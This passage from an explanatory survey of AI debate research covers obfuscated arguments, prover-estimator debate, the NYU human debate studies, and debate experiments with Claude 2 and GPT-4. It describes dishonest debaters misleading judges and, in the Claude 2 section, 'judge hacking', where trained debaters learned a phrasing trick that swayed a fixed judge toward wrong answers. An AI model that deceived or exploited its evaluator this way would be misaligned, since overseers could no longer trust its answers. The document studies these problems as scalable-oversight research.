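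A fair judge can't rule against a debater just because its argument is too long to check, since honest arguments can be long too. The honest debater might support its answer with a proof that the test for primes is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof has an error somewhere but claim not to know where. The judge then has two complicated arguments, each of which the other side says must be wrong. Checking a few steps won't settle the matter, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so are almost all the steps of the dishonest one.

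Barnes and Christiano do not think that this particular example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that an error in a proof is much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They were more worried about arguments in ordinary subjects. Their recipe for these is to pick a statement that is about 50% likely to be true if the answer being defended is false, and to build on it. In formal logic, a debater defending a false conclusion F can choose any statement A with an even chance of being true and make two claims:

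A, and "if A, then F."

Exactly one of the two claims, A and "if A, then F", is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. The debater can split both claims again in a similar way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and anyone who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true can't tell which one is false.

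As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments they wrote out for comparison did not look very different. Each one had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to favor the honest side.

An expert may still sense that something is wrong with an obfuscated argument. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics an argument about forces might look fishy when one about energy would have been simpler. But this sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a judge who has solved none. Similarly, a model that had picked up a reliable rule of thumb from its training data might reach the right answer without having an argument that a layperson could check.

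More capable debaters would not necessarily solve the problem either. A model that could factor RSA-2048 would win that debate, but an equally capable opponent could choose a longer number. The problem remains as long as finding an error takes much more work than hiding one, and training both debaters further need not change that. Further training could even make the problem worse, since people may not be very good at constructing such arguments and a trained model might be. The tactics in the earlier physics debates exploited weaknesses in the rules that better rules could address, but Barnes and Christiano had no rule to counter this tactic. They concluded that debate can only establish an argument if the argument is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it.

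There is little evidence that people can reliably do this. Barnes acknowledged in the interview that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written some obfuscated arguments and judged for themselves that the errors were hard to find, but had not systematically asked other experts to look for them.

### Making the other side find the fault

Debate can avoid obfuscated arguments by not using recursion, as in the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where one debater writes out the whole argument and the other points to a faulty step. But a model might reach an answer in a few steps that a person would need millions of steps to follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, explains that using recursion to shorten the task brings back obfuscated arguments. It suggests letting the second debater test the first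 with a related problem that the second has built around a known solution. For a claim about factors, the second debater might multiply two large primes and ask the first to recover them. If the first debater fails, its report that it found no factors in the original problem is weak evidence that none exist. This test works only in some cases.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach. Their protocol no longer requires the debater who doubts an argument to say where the error is. It gives the two debaters different jobs:

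1. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the next claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

Alice gains points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she gets it wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. The protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with the human verdict in the last round, and with his estimates for its subclaims in earlier rounds.

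Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range that could contain its smaller factor into ten parts and claims that none of them contains it. One of these ten subclaims is false, but neither debater can tell which. In the older game, Bob would have to pick the false one and would fail nine times out of ten. Here he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. On average she gains nothing, and she does no better by saying that 90% is too high, so she no longer benefits from an error that she can't find herself.

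The change makes Alice's task harder when she is honest, because Bob can cast doubt on a true claim by assigning low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol needs two assumptions to protect her. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

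chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps is much less stable. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. He then doubts each step by only one percentage point but rejects the conclusion completely, so ρ is 100.

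Under these assumptions, an honest prover can guarantee itself a minimum reward against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to zero without much more computing power than the prover has. Honesty is therefore the better strategy in the long run. The limit on a dishonest prover's reward holds even when arguments are unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful, because it may reject true claims, without making it less safe. The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, then joined the paper as co-authors.

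The guarantees are limited. They apply to average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate. The honest prover's minimum reward also shrinks quickly with each round. In a debate with five rounds below the top level, it would be about 1/4,000 of the highest reward in the final round if ρ is 4, and about one trillionth if ρ is 100, which is far too small to train on. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to find it, because its construction uses the true answers. Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows, or she could exploit errors he has no way to suspect.

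Whether the protocol solves the practical problem depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post that introduced the protocol, that their work leaves that question open. They show that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but a judge may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent.

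In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the protocol does not handle the examples that had led to the concern. It excludes arguments where errors can accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be correct. Irving agreed. Barnes also gave some reasons for optimism, namely that the method for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for every false claim, and that the honest debaters at OpenAI might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

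Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models with the protocol, using QuALITY questions and small models of one to eight billion parameters. The models did not learn to debate. The provers' subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and in a sample debate the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the story. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments and do not consider the result a refutation of the theory. Their provers failed at a more basic task, breaking a claim into relevant parts, which the human debaters at OpenAI could do in 2019.

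Barnes and Irving both want more experiments with people. Irving thinks that most studies since the OpenAI work have been too small or too shallow to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would rather test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with a debate get the right answer almost every time. A study that only tests whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, so it can devote few resources to each one.

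## Human-written arguments about a hidden story

The OpenAI team gave up statistical comparisons to study a few debates closely. Researchers at New York University then ran three studies that did make such comparisons, using QuALITY questions and human debaters. Bowman (2023), who worked on all three, explained in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that language models were not yet reliable enough at this task to make interesting debaters. The first two studies found that arguments did not help judges. In the third, the only one in which judges could not open the story at all, debate worked better than consultancy.

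### One argument for each answer

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork. The writers read each story in full and argued for one of two possible answers to each question about it. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets, passages of up to 250 characters copied from the story. Writers earned 10 cents for every judge they persuaded of a correct answer and 50 cents for an incorrect one, which is harder to defend. The published collection has 2,944 of their arguments, half of them for correct answers, about 112 stories.

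One question was what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retiring space pilot. The correct answer is that Pond did not expect people to treat him as a celebrity at an exclusive bar. The wrong answer is his behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a line in which Pond would have preferred a more tangible reward, and argued that Pond did not care for symbols of prestige. The quotation is genuine, but wanting a more useful present is not obviously humble. Nobody pointed this out, because the two arguments were written independently.

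The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then they had 90 seconds with the complete story, shown either by itself, with the snippets, or with both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right.

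The table shows how often they were right. Its rows group the questions by which of QuALITY's original readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

| Readers tempted by the wrong answer | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

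The snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points. With the arguments added, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than with snippets alone, and Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect. The snippets probably helped in part by showing judges where to look in the story. Judges with snippets took a median of 54 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for judges who searched the story unaided.

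The arguments influenced the judges, but not toward the correct answers. Judges were about 1.2 points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than the others. In a survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the snippets had been more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no such difference. Nearly a quarter of these judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading. It is sensible to ignore advice that is wrong half of the time, but doing so meant that these judges left the honest arguments unread too.

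The judges may also have had too little time, though Parrish and colleagues thought it more likely that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. Two arguments with three snippets each could total 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words, which most people need more than 90 seconds to read carefully. But in a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy hardly changed, and the extra time helped most when judges had only the story.

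### A round of counter-arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments and paid them a bonus for each judge who then chose their side. They also replaced the crowd workers with the 16 freelancers who had judged best in a pilot of 32. The judges decided once after the original arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and had up to five minutes with the story each time. In the comparison condition, they saw the snippets from both rounds but none of the arguments.

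Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with abstention in the middle and more confident answers toward the ends. Under the first set of bonuses, judges gained by answering if they were at least 60% sure. The researchers then changed the bonuses to raise this threshold to 75%, to imitate situations where a wrong answer has serious consequences. The table gives the judges' decisions after the second round.

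| Judges saw | Worth answering if | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and snippets | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and snippets | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments did not help judges under either set of bonuses, and none of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. The counter-arguments did not help either. Under the first set of bonuses, judges with arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the counter-arguments and 72.2% afterward. Judges with arguments were also confidently wrong more often than judges without them, but this difference disappeared when the bonuses made abstaining more attractive.

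Parrish and colleagues checked whether poor writing could explain the result. They read four of the stories and graded every argument about them on a ten-point scale, where ten meant they could not think of a better one. Arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 for correct answers and 7.1 for incorrect ones. They also judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for incorrect ones, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut.

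Weak language models can't explain the null results, because people wrote everything the judges read. The writers understood the stories, could say anything they liked, had money at stake and, in the second study, answered their opponents. Researchers would have had no reason to expect a different result under the same rules from a model that wrote as well as these freelancers.

One exchange suggests why even a good rebuttal might add little. The question concerns an alien ship that has captured a group of people and wants to deliver them unharmed. The correct answer is that it is taking them to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it is taking them to bounty hunters. The honest writer says that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest writer replies that the masters are probably bounty hunters, judging from context, and accuses the honest writer of hiding the masters'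 bad intentions. A judge with the story open can search for "bounty hunter" and doesn't need either writer.

Other questions, such as those about a story's mood, were harder to settle by any method because both answers could be defensible, with one only somewhat better or more complete. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make multiple-choice reading tests particularly difficult for debate.

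### Debates with no fixed end

Michael and colleagues collected their debates between February and August 2023, after running pilots the previous fall. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of study in Jewish legal reasoning. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

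A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and the two answers and gave a probability for each.
2. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge gave new probabilities, asked questions or requested particular quotations, and decided whether to continue.
4. If the debate continued, the debaters replied one after the other, and the judge returned to step 3.

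Each statement could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge received both statements in a round at the same time, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay could have revealed who was lying.

The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gave both answers 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Putting 90% on the correct answer would score about −0.15 before the deduction for length, and putting 90% on the wrong answer about −3.3. Over many debates, judges therefore did best by reporting what they really believed. The debaters' score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to their own answer, with no deduction for length. The scores determined places on a leaderboard but did not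 affect pay, which was hourly.

The judge's questions were added because of problems in the pilots. At first, the debaters argued until both agreed to stop, without the judge taking part. They could get stuck repeating the same dispute, and the judge was sometimes confused about something basic that neither debater addressed. Honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how clear their case was.

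Participants also met regularly to discuss the debates that had gone wrong. Much of the advice concerned consultancy. Judges learned to explain for themselves how the other answer could be true, so that the consultant had to find evidence against it. They also learned to ask for quotations from parts of the story the consultant had avoided. Dishonest consultants learned to look cooperative and to say that the story contained no evidence for the other side.

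### What an opponent added

Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. They began with almost no idea of the answer. In 91% of debates, their first probabilities were between 45% and 55%. The researchers estimated that judges could have reached at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4 argued in place of people, there was no significant difference between the two methods.

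The ten-point difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remained so after the researchers allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). Participants were not randomly assigned to the two methods over the same period, because the researchers only introduced consultancy in June. By then the judges had practice with debates but not with consultancies, which may have favored debate.

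Michael and colleagues also report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies and took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0. Judges needed less evidence in debates, where debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for consultants.

A debate about a spy comedy shows how an opposing debater can help the judge. In the story, the Soviet agent Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge had to decide why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats. He also tells them that he favors any disturbance close to the United States, which makes the wrong answer, that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans, plausible. After the opening statements, the judge leaned 70% toward the wrong answer. Later the judge asked the honest debater how Pashkov had framed the Cubans, and the debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves behind, in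 a stolen car, an invoice taken from them. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

In the consultancy on the same question, a dishonest consultant kept returning to Pashkov's remark about the United States. The judge asked what someone defending the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, said it would be hard to build a case on it, and left out the invoice. After the consultant's eleven statements, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but noted that evidence might be hidden. Michael and colleagues selected this example for the contrast, but this kind of failure was not unusual. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, and in 52% of all consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never obtained the key evidence.

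Consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues think they had to, because judges couldn't trust anything else they said, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it. Alternatively, two opponents may between them quote the lines that matter on both sides. The study can't separate these explanations, because it had no condition where judges saw the debaters' quotations without their arguments.

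Judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. For final verdicts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in debates and too sure of themselves in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. In debates where they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

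This matters because a supervisor could set aside the doubtful verdicts and rely on the confident ones. Bowman says the aim was for judges to settle a question only when they had fully satisfactory evidence, even if that left many debates undecided. The participants had worked at this for several hours a week over several months, and judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. Bowman concluded that no easy improvement would make the method really robust.

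### Why judges still chose wrong answers

Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and noted what had gone wrong, often listing more than one problem. There were only about 25 of each, so a single case changes the percentages below by about four points.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story. In 21%, the honest debater had not responded to the other side. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because more skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes, though they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. Their dishonest debaters may also have missed winning strategies. These omissions are hard to spot in a transcript because a reader would have to think of a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

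The judges made mistakes of their own. In 38% of the debates they judged wrongly, they overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge already had. In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. The scoring rule should have discouraged stopping this early. For a well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth the scoring penalty if it raises that figure to 92%. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges also took their own time and effort into account, and they suggest requiring an extra round after an opening statement or a change of mind.

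In 8% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater said something false and was caught. Some had misread the story, but at least one honest debater lied on purpose, expecting it to help. The 2018 proposal told judges to rule against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because their debaters were fallible, and asked judges only to decide which answer was correct, though judges usually punished obvious lies anyway.

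Obfuscated arguments, which had stopped the OpenAI project, were not a significant problem in these debates. A debater who doubted a claim about the story could look for a contradicting line to quote, and the judge could trust the quotation. The physics debaters had no text that could settle a dispute. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) cautions that the positive result comes from a single domain.

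### Explaining the different results

These papers measured the benefit of debate against different baselines, and almost every other design feature also differed, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other, despite what the titles suggest.

| Feature | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Open-ended (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it | All of it | Quotations only |
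| Time for judging | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per decision | No limit, but a small penalty per round |
| Exchange | One argument per side | Argument and counter-argument | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Judge's questions | None | None | After every round |
| People arguing | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same 19 people who debated |
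| Debaters' incentive | Cash for each judge persuaded | Cash for each judge persuaded | Leaderboard |
| Judges' incentive | Cash for correct answers | Cash for correct answers and justified confidence | Leaderboard score for accurate probabilities |
| Compared with | Snippets without arguments | Snippets without arguments | Consultancy |

The last row resolves part of the contradiction. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and evidence from both sides, while the 2023 study tested whether two debaters are better than one consultant. Both results could be right if most of the benefit comes from evidence that opponents have selected. Khan and colleagues later found some support for this with language models as debaters and judges. Their judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because free text made it easier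 to defend wrong answers.

Of the other explanations, a shortage of time has the most evidence against it. In the first study's pilot, accuracy barely changed when judges had 120 seconds instead of 60, and in the second study the arguments still did not help judges who had five minutes. A single rebuttal, also tested in the second study, was not enough to make the arguments useful.

Michael and colleagues suggest that their debaters were more careful because the debates had no fixed end. A writer who knows that nobody will reply can risk a lie that a debater facing another round would avoid. No one has tested this directly. Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates between language models from one round to six, and their model judges were most accurate after one or two. But the number of rounds was fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test whether uncertainty about the end keeps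 debaters honest.

Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with and without the ability to question the debaters, although questions had seemed important in the pilots. This surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge direct the debate toward whatever is still unclear. Their debaters were language models, and the result may not hold for human debaters, who might make better use of a judge's questions. It does show that a hidden-text debate can succeed without questions from the judge.

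Hiding the story is the most plausible explanation for the different results. Judges who can search the text may learn more from it than from two people they have reason to distrust, and they have to rely on the debaters only when the text is hidden. Khan and colleagues give the same reason for hiding the text in their experiments. When a model judge had the same information as the debaters, it could ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge, and debate did not improve its accuracy.

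With human judges this remains a conjecture, because nobody has published a comparison of the same arguments with and without access to the story. Parrish and colleagues came close in the pilot of their two-turn study, where judges gave two answers before they could open the story and a third afterward. Some judges saw only snippets, while others also saw arguments. The researchers used the pilot to choose their judges and set the time limit, and they did not report the accuracy of the answers at each stage in the paper.

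The effects of skill and practice are also untested. The participants in 2023 knew the dishonest side's methods from having used them, and they learned the correct answer after every debate. The two best judges were right in all of their combined 36 debates, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. But the crowd workers also had immediate feedback, and their accuracy rose by only about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten. Easier questions might also have helped. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, which should have excluded many of the debatable ones that caused problems in the two-turn study.

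To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one feature at a time and run enough debates for each version, which is slow with people. The 2023 study took nearly a year from first pilots to final results. QuALITY also limits how long a debate can run because, as Bowman points out, debaters who keep quoting will eventually show the judge the whole story. Michael and colleagues expected that researchers could test new rules much faster once language models could debate.

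## What a language model must be able to do before it can debate

A language model can write a fluent argument without being able to debate. The experiments with human debaters relied on at least five abilities, and early language models had only some of them. If a debater lacks any of them, researchers can still compute the judge's accuracy, but it no longer measures how well debate works.

| Ability | What happens without it | What the judge's accuracy then reflects |
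|---|---|---|
| Arguing an assigned side | The debater hints at the other answer or admits it | How easily the judge spots a reluctant debater |
| Quoting accurately | Genuine evidence fails the software check | How carefully each debater copies text |
| Finding the opponent's error | False claims stand | Which answer sounds more plausible |
| Answering the opponent | Each side gives a separate speech | How persuasive two unconnected arguments are |
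| Staying coherent over several rounds | Later statements repeat or contradict earlier ones | Mostly the opening statements |

A weakness in one debater also biases the result. An honest debater who misses errors makes judges look less accurate. A dishonest debater who lies badly makes them look more accurate than they would be against a good liar, so high accuracy does not prove that a model can debate.

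### Finding a flaw and explaining it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) studied the search for errors without a debate. They trained five language models of different sizes to imitate critiques that people had written. The models read a text and a summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story, and had to point out a flaw in the summary. In one example, the summary gives the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game.

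To test whether such critiques were useful, the researchers asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques from the best model.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault than smaller models' summaries. They could also use a critique to improve a summary, while the smallest models gained little or nothing from one. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible." The improvement with size was less consistent on artificial tasks, such as adding numbers or alphabetizing words, and people still wrote considerably more helpful critiques than the best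 model.

The researchers also compared how well a model could recognize a flawed answer with how well it could explain the flaw to a person. They found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models, and concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words. An honest debater with this limitation would be like Barnes in the debate about water pipes, who was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not say where. The study also could not show whether a model's objection would hold up against a reply, because nobody defended the summaries.

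### One argument each from Claude 2

Anthropic's first attempts at debate failed because the models did not engage with their opponents' arguments and could not stay coherent over several rounds, according to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The team, led by Ansh Radhakrishnan, then stopped having the models respond to each other. Instead, Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote one argument for each answer to a question about a QuALITY story hidden from the judge. Neither argument could draw on the other, so a debater could anticipate likely objections but never had to answer a real one.

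Software checked every marked quotation against the story. Even a harmless copying error made a quotation "unverified," and the judge, another version of Claude 2, had instructions to trust only verified ones. In one published example, the debaters argued over where a character named Dan took another named Blote. The correct answer was a prison, and the wrong one was a time machine factory. The honest debater quoted a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and their vehicle passes through a barred door, but the quotation failed the check. The dishonest debater's quotations all passed, and it claimed that nothing in the story suggested a prison. With a second turn, the honest debater could have corrected its quotation and challenged that claim.

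The researchers first made Claude 2 more persuasive without training it. They used best-of-N, which generates N arguments and keeps the one that a scoring model rates most convincing. The scoring model was the debate judge, which rated each argument with a placeholder sentence in place of the opponent's argument. Larger values of N raised the debater's Elo rating, a measure of debating strength computed from wins and losses, as in chess. Because the same judge picked the arguments and decided the debates, the researchers regarded this result mainly as a check that their method worked.

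They then trained the debater by self-play. The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model computes before turning them into probabilities:

reward for the argument for A = ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)

reward for the argument for B = ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)

Here ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) are the judge's logits for the two answers. Their difference is the logarithm of the odds the judge gives A. If the judge considers A 75% likely, the argument for A earns about 1.1 points and the argument for B loses the same amount. The formula rewards persuading the judge, regardless of which answer is correct.

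That information came only through the judge. While the debater trained, the researchers trained the judge on 1,586 questions to pick the correct answer after reading the arguments. They tested it on 500 other questions and compared it with a judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Judge without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
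| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Only the judge that was shown arguments improved with training, so it had probably learned to read arguments better, not just to guess from the wording of the answers. Training the judge also stopped a trick that debaters had learned in early runs with a fixed judge. When defending a wrong answer, they began by saying that the correct one might seem right at first glance, but that a closer look favored theirs. This easily swayed the fixed judge. It was an early case of judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting a judge's weaknesses rather than by being right.

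The debaters improved too. Bowman reported a gain of about 100 Elo points, enough for an optimized debater to beat an unoptimized one about 64% of the time. But judges were not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger. The update suggests that the models of the time were too weak to show such an effect, but the experiment could not test this. Khan and colleagues later found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, found no such effect with seven debater models.

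When one of the Claude 2 debaters was stronger than the other, the verdict depended heavily on which side the stronger one defended. Training made the judge less vulnerable to this, but the weaker debater still did not reliably win when it defended the correct answer.

### GPT-4 in place of the debating team

Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt the full exchange in place of the human debaters in 87 debates and the human consultants in 76 consultancies. The judges were still human. The researchers gave GPT-4 the rules and two complete stories with sample transcripts, and instructed it to attack the opponent's arguments, respond to the judge and never use the same quotation twice.

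| Measure | Human debate | GPT-4 debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 78% | 74% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 127 | 402 | 169 |
| Quoted text that repeated earlier quotations | 3% | 35% | 2% | 26% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.20 | −1.24 | −1.16 |

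GPT-4 could keep a debate going but did little to answer its opponent. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave it 1.6 for engaging with the other side's arguments and gave human debaters 2.5. It also kept repeating quotations despite its instructions, and judges often complained that they could not get it to give new ones.

A judge who gave each answer a 50% chance and stopped at once would score −1, and only the judges of human debates averaged better than that. Judges of GPT-4's debates picked the right answer 78% of the time, but they lost so many points for extra rounds and confident mistakes that they averaged below −1.

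Replacing GPT-4 with people raised the judges' accuracy by six points in debate and lowered it by six points in consultancy. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that debate works better with more skilled debaters, while a more skilled consultant is more dangerous. This fits the theory of debate, but the evidence is weak. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers added GPT-4 late in the study, after the mix of participants had changed. They also acknowledge that better instructions might have made GPT-4 a better debater.

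### Arguing for an answer the model knows is wrong

GPT-4 was particularly bad at lying. Judges reached the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% when the dishonest consultant was human. They did worse, at 74%, when GPT-4 defended the correct answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can easily spot a clumsy lie, whereas an honest consultant may never fully remove the suspicion that something is missing. Judges also learned to ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story or make the case for the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was lying. The 80% accuracy in its consultancies is therefore weak evidence of how well judges would do against a competent liar.

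GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a similar problem. In the tests described in the LessWrong post *AI debate stability addressing self defeating responses*, its arguments undermined the side it was supposed to defend, which made the debates trivial.

More capable models did not immediately solve this. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, a post from May 2024, describes a project in which people who could not program decided which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Language models argued for the correct or the incorrect output. After two pilots, the researchers abandoned the project in this form, mainly because they could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

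It isn't clear how much of this was due to a lack of ability. Developers train chat models to be helpful and honest, which works against a role that requires lying. Michael and colleagues suspect that this training contributed to GPT-4's poor performance. A question may also be too easy for anyone to defend a wrong answer well. Michael and colleagues warn that if researchers use only models trained to be honest, dishonest strategies might first emerge in much more capable systems, before honest debaters have learned to counter them.

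### Knowing the answer and winning the argument

The code project also shows that answering a question and debating it are separate abilities. The researchers had difficulty with arguments for wrong outputs on easy questions, where knowing the right output does not help a debater defend the wrong one. The models in the critique study may have had a related problem with honest arguments, if they recognized flaws that they did not explain.

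A debater may also lack knowledge rather than debating skill. Bowman wanted to run debates on GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions written by people with PhD-level training. Experts from other fields do poorly on these questions even after half an hour or more with Google. In December 2023, Bowman said that language models were not yet good enough to debate them, and noted that GPT-4 with a search tool answered only 39% correctly. A debater assigned the correct answer may not know why it is correct, and can then offer only a plausible justification, as its opponent can. By 2024, Kenton and colleagues were including GPQA questions in their debates.

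Debaters need less knowledge of their own in the hidden-text design because the story contains the relevant information, although they still have to understand it. This is one reason a model that could not have debated chemistry could still debate a science fiction story.

A newer debater usually argues better and makes fewer mistakes about the subject than an older one, so if judges become more accurate, researchers can't easily tell which improvement is responsible. Best-of-N largely avoids this problem because the same model, with the same knowledge, produces all the arguments, and only their persuasiveness changes. Anthropic's comparison of weaker and stronger versions of Claude 2 was therefore a fairly direct test of persuasiveness, though only within the range a single model could reach.

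### How newer models rebut and concede

More recent models can argue either side of many questions, but few studies measure how well they answer an opponent. *DS@GT at Touché* (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025) tested six leading models from three companies in structured debates, where they could draw on a collection of existing arguments. It found that the models did well when given relevant arguments but tended to be wordy, which would leave less room for evidence and replies in a debate with a strict length limit.

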